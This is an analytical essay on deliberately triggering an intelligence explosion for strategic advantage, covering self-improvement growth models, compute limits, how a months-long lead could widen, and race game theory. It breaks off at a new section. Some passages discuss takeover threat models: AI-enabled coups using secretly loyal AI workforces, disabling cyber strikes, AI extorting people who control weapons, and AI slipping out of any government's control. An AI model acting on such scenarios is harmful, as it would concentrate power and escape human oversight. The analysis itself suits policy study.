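# Deliberately triggering an intelligence explosion for strategic advantage

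## What it means to trigger an intelligence explosion on purpose

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each system helps build a better one, which does the next round of research faster or more cheaply, and advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The loop can run through a whole research operation that includes AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, and it does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

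Nobody has set off an intelligence explosion, and experts disagree about whether anyone could. But the leading AI companies already aim to automate their own research, and a company or government that set off an intelligence explosion before its rivals might end up far ahead of them, which gives it a motive to start one on purpose. Whether anyone would act on that motive, and how competition would affect the choice, depends on what exactly they would be starting.

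### Good, Vinge and the wish to build it

The British statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. People would then not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

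Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. He seems to have thought that a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task would also be better at dealing with whatever threatens them. He wanted it for humanity's sake, not to gain an advantage over a rival power. He later changed his mind. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that opening sentence, because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

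Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made the competitive argument in full five years before that note, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was deadly afraid of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage too large to pass up. Outlawing such advances would only ensure that somebody else made them first. Vinge offered this as an observation about incentives and did not model it. He took for granted that rivals cannot see or punish one another's breaches of a ban. His argument is still the core of most later arguments for racing.

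### The software loop, step by step

A company might have a few thousand researchers and a fixed stock of compute, meaning the hardware and running time it uses to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. At first, its AI systems help with parts of the research, such as writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. As the systems improve, they take on more of the tasks and do each one faster. Once they can do all of the research, the size of the research workforce depends on how many copies of them the company's chips can run rather than on hiring.

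In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The company has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and a model uses about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's, and it would be lower if expert work needed much longer chains of reasoning.

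This workforce then looks for better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways to run models. These improvements let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements, repeating the cycle.

AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips, or by running the mines and factories that produce them. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into factories and building up a usable stock takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought's rough odds that progress would accelerate are 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design added, and 90% with chip production as well. An actor in a hurry would still start with software, and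 specifically with the refinements that follow a model's initial training, since those take the least time. Software also suits an actor who wants an advantage over a rival, because a single company can run the whole loop on its own premises, out of sight.

### How fast the loop could run

Easy discoveries tend to come first, so each further gain takes more research than the last. But each gain also enlarges the workforce. The balance between these two effects depends on the returns to research effort (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

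The pace follows from that definition. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of research work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let C be all the research effort spent up to now. By the definition of r, a rise of one per cent in C raises S by r per cent. With full automation, the effort that goes into C each day is proportional to S, because a doubling of efficiency puts twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. So C grows each day by a fraction proportional to S/C, and S grows by r times that fraction. Since C is itself proportional to S^(1/r), the result is

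growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the pace of progress stays constant. If r is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, and the pace halves by the time efficiency has risen sixteenfold. If r is above 1, each gain makes the next come sooner.

Suppose that r is 1.5 and that efficiency is rising sixfold a year when full automation begins. The exponent is one third, so the pace is ten times as fast once efficiency has risen a thousandfold. At the starting pace a thousandfold rise would take almost four years. With the acceleration it takes 0.9 / [(1 − 1/r) × ln 6] years, which comes to about a year and a half. From then on, what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. The answer is sensitive to r:

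| r | Exponent (1 − 1/r) | Rise in efficiency needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 1,000,000-fold | about 3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1,000-fold | about 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | about 130-fold | about 1.1 years |

These values of r span Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the three estimates, assume that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months (a little over sixfold a year), and find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The pace of improvement reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 months.

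The agreement with the middle row looks a little closer than it is. Their exponent equals 1 − 1/r only if doubling the number of researchers working in parallel doubles their output. In the averaged estimates it more than doubles output, whereas economists usually assume it less than doubles output because people duplicate one another's efforts. With the formula 1 − 1/r, the same average r, about 1.4, gives roughly 21 months.

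The uncertainty in r matters more than a difference of a few months. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three allow for a loop that dies down. The historical data also come from years when compute grew very quickly. Some software improvements help only on large machines, and an estimate that credits software with those gains overestimates r for a period when hardware stays fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes them too low.

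### Is the loop strong enough?

The formula assumes that AI already does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It then multiplies three quantities: the return to research, estimated at about 1; the capability gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 on the paper's scale; and the extra research that each index point makes possible. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each index point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

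The record so far falls short. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and in a company survey its engineers put the productivity gain from using Claude at fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. (They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration is the weaker condition, and a software-driven explosion in the ordinary sense needs at least that.)

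I would be wrong to read much precision into the 15%.

The threshold is based on an estimate that software efficiency triples each year. One of the other estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year, which by the same calculation would put the threshold near 7%, below the reported 9%.

Even if the loop gets going, limited compute could still hold it back. Research needs experiments and experiments need chips, so a vast automated workforce might spend its time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether thinking can substitute for experiments. They collected wages, headcounts and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 firm-years, and measured how the mix of compute and staff shifted as their relative prices changed. The elasticity of substitution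 describes this response. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute, and if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

Their answer depends on how they measure the input. The elasticity is 2.58 when the input is raw compute, but about zero when it is the number of experiments at close to the size of the leading models, which take more compute as those models grow. In the second case, an explosion could happen only if research would accelerate even with a constant human staff, which they find fairly implausible.

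Neither result is strong evidence. Because they lacked data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every firm in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, it could distort both estimates, especially the pessimistic one.

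Tasks that AI cannot do could also slow an intelligence explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, and separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but the tasks that only people can do still hold up the research. Greater capability lets AI do more of those tasks, but the same computing power must then be spread over more tasks. An explosion needs a return above 1 for both. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't address the problem that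 Whitfill and Wu raise.

Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks. Much of AI research is similar, but most of biology is not. During an explosion, AI might therefore advance far in some fields while the need for laboratory results slows its progress in others.

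Taken literally, the formula with r = 1.5 sends efficiency to infinity about two months after the pace has risen tenfold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) replaces this smooth curve with separate rounds of improvement. A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, cannot reach infinity, so growth can do so only if the time per round, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, if the first doubling took two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can keep shrinking like that. He finds it more plausible that progress would climb from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, hold there for a while and level off.

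That would still be an intelligence explosion. In the worked example, though, if each round needs a three-month training run, only six rounds fit into eighteen months, and each has to multiply efficiency by a little more than three. Growth of sixfold a year multiplies efficiency by about 1.6 each quarter. Improvements that don't need a full training run would ease the constraint, but nobody knows how much they can contribute.

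Another philosopher, David Thorstad, makes the most thorough sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would improve at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed human intelligence. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the falling productivity of research, and points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains at tasks such as chess.

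The chess argument is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same history is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Falling research productivity is a serious objection, but r already accounts for it, and estimates of r are above 1 at least as often as below. Thorstad's strongest point is about limits, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1. The important question is how much improvement is possible before then. Forethought's guess for software, with large uncertainty, is a factor of about a trillion, while the worked example needs a factor of a thousand. An explosion much smaller than the one Thorstad argues against could still change who is ahead.

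### Degrees of intent, and drift

"Trigger" is a slightly misleading word because a weak form of the loop is already running, and no known single action would turn it into a strong one. Anyone who decides to speed it up today doesn't know whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion. Intent therefore has to be judged by the decisions that strengthen the loop, and by what the people who made them knew and wanted.

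The mildest case is a company that makes research automation a goal. Published targets, budgets and deadlines are enough to show that a company has this goal, and Chan and colleagues describe the frontier companies as having it. The goal alone is weak evidence of intent to trigger an intelligence explosion, since firms often automate work to save money. Pursuing it becomes deliberate triggering if the people who set the goal know that an intelligence explosion may follow. Two of the companies would find it hard to claim they didn't know, because Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper with Chan, and in it they warn that automation might soon set one off. Their warning doesn't show that they want this to happen.

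A company takes a bigger step if it hands the research over to its AI systems when it has evidence that they are close to sustaining their own improvement. The systems then choose the experiments and launch the training runs while people look on. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company may still keep people in charge of the research when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost. Handing it over is then a choice, and the evidence of that choice would be mostly internal, such as the company's own estimates of its research returns, the minutes of a decision to widen internal use, or a change in who signs off on a training run. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on several of these matters, and Ord suggests that companies report their generation times.

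A company or government might take the same step to beat a rival. Ord lists as a danger of recursive self-improvement that it would widen the gap between a leader and a competitor a few months behind, but a leader who wants to win would see that as a benefit. This motive is the hardest to prove, because executives have reason to exaggerate a rival's progress when they want to fend off regulation and to deny a race when they fear provoking one. Their conduct is better evidence than their statements, especially when it changes with the rival's position. For example, a company might drop a safety test the week after a competitor's release, or offer to wait if others wait and then keep its word when they do. Such conduct helps show whether the company would have gone ahead at the same speed with nobody behind it.

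Drifting into an intelligence explosion requires none of these decisions. A coding tool saves time, so everyone adopts it. The tool then produces more code than people can review, so a manager brings in an automated reviewer. Agents run experiments overnight because the chips would otherwise sit idle. Each step makes sense on its own, and nobody considers their combined effect. Vinge's argument about competition applies to drift at least as well as to a deliberate plan, because it requires only that each separate advance brings an advantage.

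Drift would appear as a steady rise in the share of research that AI does, with no meeting or document at which somebody chose the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement. A rising share also does not show what anyone intended. Economic models do not help identify intent either, because they mostly assume that automation happens once the technology allows it. Cunningham and colleagues list the decision to automate among the things they have yet to model.

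In practice, drift and intent can be hard to tell apart, because managers may understand where the small steps lead and prefer not to discuss it. The difference would become clear if they had to choose. Ord mentions several measures that would force a choice: a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, a compulsory pause at set levels, and a rule that people keep meaningful control. If a company's leaders consider such a limit and reject it, knowing what may follow, they have decided to let the loop run.

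## Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive

Anyone who speeds up an intelligence explosion to beat a rival is betting that whoever starts first will stay ahead and be able to use the lead. The largest possible gain is a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as having technology and other strengths that would allow an actor to achieve "complete world domination". A smaller lead might win a war or a market but still leave rivals able to refuse the leader's demands.

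Mateusz, who examined the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that advocates of racing tend to merge several claims: that some AI technology could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort, and that the effort would still be worthwhile once China had responded. The first may be true without the others, but a government deciding whether to start needs all of them to be true.

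In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. He thought that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The United States and China would both have such systems if China could get that many chips, but if export controls stopped it, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. Amodei said it was unclear whether that situation would last.

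*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says that a country with powerful AI could set tens of millions of expert-level systems to work on strategy, drones, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind, it says, might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The leading American and Chinese developers are months apart, not three years. But if AI research ran ten times as fast, four months would bring as much progress as forty months do today. A lead that hardly matters now could then become a military advantage like that of Marines over swordsmen, even if the rival's only mistake was starting slightly later. Together, Amodei's two essays make about the strongest possible case for starting first.

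### How a four-month gap could widen

Suppose two developers follow the same path four months apart, with r = 1.5 and efficiency rising sixfold a year when full automation begins. On the day the leader automates its research, it is about 1.8 times as efficient as the follower, because a sixfold rise over a year is a 1.8-fold rise over four months. From then on, the pace formula gives the leader's efficiency after t years as (1 − 0.597t)^(−3) times its starting level, where 0.597 is one third of ln 6. The follower's efficiency follows the same curve four months later.

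| Months since the leader automated | Leader's pace (start = 1) | Rise in leader's efficiency | Leader's advantage over follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none yet | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 | 2.5 | 15-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 15 | 3.9 | 61-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 18 | 10 | 1,000-fold | 27-fold |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The gap barely changes in the first year, and most of the widening comes in the last three months. A 27-fold advantage equals about 22 months of progress at the original pace, still short of Amodei's three years. The leader would reach three years about five weeks later, when its pace had risen to 25 times the original.

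Within four months, the follower can do whatever the leader can do today, but the amount of progress made in four months keeps growing. The formula therefore gives the leader a large but temporary lead. To make it last, the leader has to use the four months to do something the follower cannot undo, such as crippling the follower's data centres, cutting off its chip supply or building an industry it cannot match.

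The example also depends on AI already doing all the research at both developers, r staying at 1.5, and twice as many automated researchers doing twice as much research without waiting for experiments. Both developers must have the same fixed stock of chips, nobody can steal or imitate anything, and software must not run out of room to improve. To turn the result into power over a rival, the leader must also be able to convert better software into weapons or industry before the follower catches up.

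Whether the gap widens depends on r. With r at 0.8, the leader's initial 1.8-fold advantage shrinks to about 1.4-fold by the time its efficiency has risen sixteenfold. A developer then gains little by starting first, apart from what it can sell in the meantime.

### Theft, imitation and open models

A rival who steals the weights of the leader's best model (the numbers set by training that make up the model) skips the months of research that went into it. At the eighteen-month mark of the example, one theft could close most of a 27-fold gap. Some of the gap might remain, because the thief would also need the leader's training methods and the code that runs the model, which account for some of the efficiency. The faster the leader pulls away, the more a rival gains from a single theft, so the leader most needs strong security when it is under the most pressure to move quickly.

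Parker Whitfill, who studied compute bottlenecks with Wu, has also doubted that self-improvement would lock in a lead. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a fast follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9. The follower would then be ahead without having paid for the earlier steps. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop its best model from helping competitors, and Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown how it could do that by legal or technical means.

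The leader could keep its best models to itself and sell only weaker or narrower ones. Or it could sell the best ones but ration their use, since running automated researchers takes a lot of compute and a heavy user would stand out. There are small-scale precedents. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and it hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors can't learn from it. Restricting access in this way seems good enough for an explosion that lasts a year or two. A company that believed it could gain a decisive advantage would presumably give up some sales to get it. But it would still need investors willing to pay for the chips without those sales, and it would have to guard against theft.

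How much rivals gain by following can be partly measured. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about four months. The worked example uses the same gap, and the follower could be almost anyone with enough chips. But the estimate understates how far open-weight models trail the models companies run internally, because it compares only released models.

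ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts China's gap with the US at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. If the estimate is right, following cuts the gap by about half. According to the article, Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, and buy the same training environments more cheaply. Spies and published research also help.

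If the explosion were secret, followers would lose much of the slipstream. On the path in the example, a follower six and a half months behind would face a 76-fold disadvantage when the leader's pace was tenfold, and one thirteen and a half months behind would face a disadvantage of about 460-fold. These numbers depend heavily on the formula, but secrecy could plausibly matter more to the leader than the size of its initial lead.

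So far, there is no sign that automation is widening the American lead. In January 2025 Amodei described DeepSeek's V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap from late 2026 is, if anything, slightly smaller, even though American companies had handed a growing share of their research to AI in the meantime. The two figures come from different methods. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loop does not yet sustain itself would explain why the gap hasn't widened, but it also means that the argument for a lasting lead rests on a process nobody has observed.

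### Chips, and how long the window stays open

The example gives both developers the same number of chips, and the result can reverse if the follower has more. Suppose the follower has twice as many and improves twice as fast at any given level of efficiency. It starts four months late and catches up four months after that, when both have raised their efficiency a little under fivefold, then pulls ahead. In practice, doubling the chips might somewhat less than double the pace, but a modest head start still does little to make up for having far fewer chips.

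In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers that a more important edge than a few months of research. Besides speeding up research, the extra compute could later run more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. If a Chinese developer automated its research four months before the Americans did, it would be 1.8 times as efficient, but the Americans would still have about five times its research capacity. This weakens the case for haste in the United States, where people make that case most often.

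The nine-to-one figure compares countries, but companies do the research. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American companies each held a quarter of the American total, each would have little more than twice the compute of a single pooled Chinese project. Among American companies with similar stocks of chips, a few months' start matters as much as it does in the example. The incentive to go first may therefore be stronger between two American companies than between the United States and China.

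Software gains must also have a limit, which the follower reaches four months after the leader. How long a large lead lasts depends on that limit. In the example, the leader's advantage stays above tenfold for about three months if software can improve a thousandfold in total. If software can improve a trillionfold, which is Forethought's rough guess, the advantage stays above tenfold for about seven and a half months. It lasts no longer because, under the formula, the remaining improvements take only weeks.

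A milder explosion could, oddly, give the leader more time. In Ord's picture, the pace climbs to a much higher level and then holds steady. If it stopped rising at ten times the original pace, the gap would grow to nearly 400-fold and stay above tenfold for about eighteen months before the follower reached the same pace. Across these versions, the leader has between three and eighteen months to make a temporary lead permanent.

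### What the leader could do with it

A lead of a few months leaves little time to build anything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with slower progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Most weapons probably fall into these slower fields because they need testing, materials and production lines.

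In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what exactly the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. The country with the best model may not have the best robots, and a drone needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as software. To matter, the lead would have to give one side a specific advantage, such as cyberattacks that the other could neither detect nor recover from. Amodei's own 2025 essay lends Bauschard some support. Amodei argued that if China drew level in AI, its industrial base could help it take a commanding lead overall, and so conceded that the best model is only part of national power.

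A disabling cyber strike is the most feasible use of a lead of a few months, because it is software that the leader could prepare on the chips it already has. The strike could target military communications, power grids or the rival's data centres. With more time, AI might find missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles by combining data from many sensors, or it might improve missile defence enough to stop whatever survived an attack. A state that could do those things reliably would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation, which would come close to Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

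James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that none of this is likely to succeed against a nuclear-armed state. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and he means it to apply to superintelligence as well as to lesser systems. The key to nuclear deterrence, in his account, is that a state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To undo that, a leader would need either a strike that disarms its rival or an almost perfect defence, and Fearon offers a countermeasure to each method of getting one:

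| What the leader might try | How the rival could respond |
|---|---|
| Disable nuclear command systems by cyberattack | Disconnect them more thoroughly from outside networks; use printed tables of random codes |
| Find and destroy submarines, bombers and mobile missiles at the same moment | Add decoys, hide weapons, move submarines to inland waters such as Lake Baikal |
| Intercept the missiles that remain | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or devices smuggled in beforehand |

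Many of these responses need no advanced AI. For example, a general can make a route of attack unpredictable to any computer, however intelligent, by tossing a coin in private to choose it. The attacker must get thousands of steps right the first time without being able to rehearse the whole operation, and its planners could not calculate a trustworthy probability of success. The effects of a cyberattack on command systems would also wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or a change of government.

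Fearon's argument seems right about invasion. A leader with only a few months would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan, and he doubts that many leaders would. But the argument has two weaknesses. It excludes AI that could manipulate or extort the people who control the weapons, because Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that. It also depends on a rival noticing the danger in time to respond. The example allows eighteen months between automation and the tenfold pace, which is enough to disperse weapons and cut network connections but perhaps not enough to develop new weapons. Secrecy would leave the rival even less time.

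Fearon also concedes that, below the nuclear threshold, better targeting or the ability to shut down an enemy's communications while protecting one's own could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while. If China attacked Taiwan, he says, it might matter who had such targeting first. He compares nuclear powers in a crisis to bidders at an auction, where the side that cares more can keep raising the risk. A lead in AI would therefore help most in disputes over things the other side values less than its survival.

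A large advantage in power has not always been decisive. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger power failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He also cites the people of North Sentinel Island, who have driven off visitors with Stone Age weapons. The island is a weak example, since no modern state has had much reason to force its way in. The wars are better evidence, and they suggest that the world domination Bostrom describes would take more than the power to win battles.

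Faster economic growth is another route to power, but it takes longer. RAND, an American policy research organisation, contrasts two views of this route. One view is that AGI will spread as earlier technologies did, with the leader's advantage shrinking as rivals invest and imitate. The other is that AGI differs enough from earlier technologies that the leader could make its advantage permanent. Fearon would add that even a huge economic lead would not allow its holder to invade a nuclear power, although it could buy allies, markets and influence.

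*Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a model that compares a leader and a follower in AI capability, in the use of AI across the economy, and in computing infrastructure. When better AI speeds up AI progress, the gap between them grows without limit. But an intelligence explosion is only one of several ways to reach a decisive advantage in the model, and a follower that catches up in capability may still lag in deployment and data centres. If chips, power stations and customers can produce a lasting lead on their own, a country already ahead in them has less reason to accept the risks of triggering an explosion to gain an advantage faster.

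A four-month lead would most likely bring great but temporary superiority in software, which would be useful in cyber operations and limited wars. It would probably not give a decisive strategic advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons. People who want to race could answer that even a small chance of gaining a decisive advantage, or of a rival gaining one, justifies the attempt. Whether it does depends on how likely the attempt is to end in disaster and on who would control the advantage.

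### Who would hold the advantage

A company would most likely hold the advantage first, because companies build the leading systems, although Amodei writes about nations. A government could take control of the company or direct its work, but it would first have to understand what the company had, and officials might learn of it late if the intelligence explosion were fast.

In a position paper, Anthropic argues that the outcome depends partly on where the most capable AI is built first, because the political system there will shape the rules for its use. It wants democratically elected governments to shape those rules. Amodei is less trusting in his June 2026 essay. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and recalls that the East India Company grew powerful enough to act like a state.

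The holder could also be a handful of people inside either. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military official might use AI to seize power. Such a person could create an AI workforce secretly loyal to them alone, and perhaps give it command of robots and drones. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. Amodei likewise argues that a trained soldier is more likely than a drone to object to an unlawful order.

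Nuclear weapons protect a country from foreign armies, but not from a coup by its own president or the head of a company on its territory. A coup is also much easier than world domination, because the plotters need to control only one government and would already have access to its buildings, networks and staff. A secret lead of a few months might be enough to end self-government in the United States, even if it were too small to subdue China.

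An official who backs a race so that America will win has to ask who in America would be in charge afterwards. Fearon thinks that if AI did confer godlike powers, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them. Bauschard goes further and asks why a system powerful enough to sweep aside factories, armies and alliances would stay under American control at all.

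## Models of a race between rivals

A government may expect an intelligence explosion to be dangerous and doubt that it could keep the resulting lead, but still start one because it expects a rival to do so. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when that reasoning is sound and when it leaves everyone worse off.

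Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) took up a dispute between writers who wanted laws to slow AI down and others who replied, as Vinge had, that competition would defeat such laws. Some of these skeptics pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman considered how AI differs from the nuclear case, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison. They imagined a state that launches an AI version of the Manhattan Project to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems, then deliberately sets off an intelligence explosion to widen that lead.

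In their account, nuclear weapons are dangerous mostly when used, but AI could cause a catastrophe while people are still developing it. The Manhattan Project's scientists did calculate whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, and found it extremely improbable. History therefore offers little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a larger risk. An AI accident would threaten everyone, while the gains from being first would go to one state, so each state has a reason to accept more risk than is good for the world as a whole.

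A country could also gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a nuclear treaty. Other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand the punishment. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

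### A race that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

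A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The model excludes teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what the gamble is worth. If the follower stands back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Standing back is at least as good if

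s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

Suppose both teams start with full precautions. While s is above Δ/e, the follower gains by cutting corners, and the leader must also cut some to stay ahead. The cuts stop at s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5 both teams would be better off if neither had cut anything: the leader would expect 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. (Even riskier outcomes can also be stable at enmity 0.5, since a team that expects to lose pays nothing for being reckless. Armstrong and colleagues report the safest one.)

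The model measures a lead by the amount of safety a follower would have to give up to overcome it. Suppose that complete precautions add a year to a project. A four-month lead is then a third of a unit, and the probability of disaster is 33% at enmity 0.5 and 67% at enmity 1. If complete precautions added only two months, the leader could take all of them and still win. The danger therefore depends on how the lead compares with the time that safety work takes, which nobody knows for an intelligence explosion.

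Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. In the table, n is the number of teams and x is the winner's capability. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ. The percentages show the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
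|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands might win without taking extra risks, so it has less reason to take them than a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind. At high enmity, knowing every team's capability is never safer than knowing only one's own, but at lower enmity it can be, as with two teams at enmity 0.5.

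Adding teams usually raises the danger, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three conditions, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They add that keeping capabilities secret might help when enmity is high, but that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

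### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

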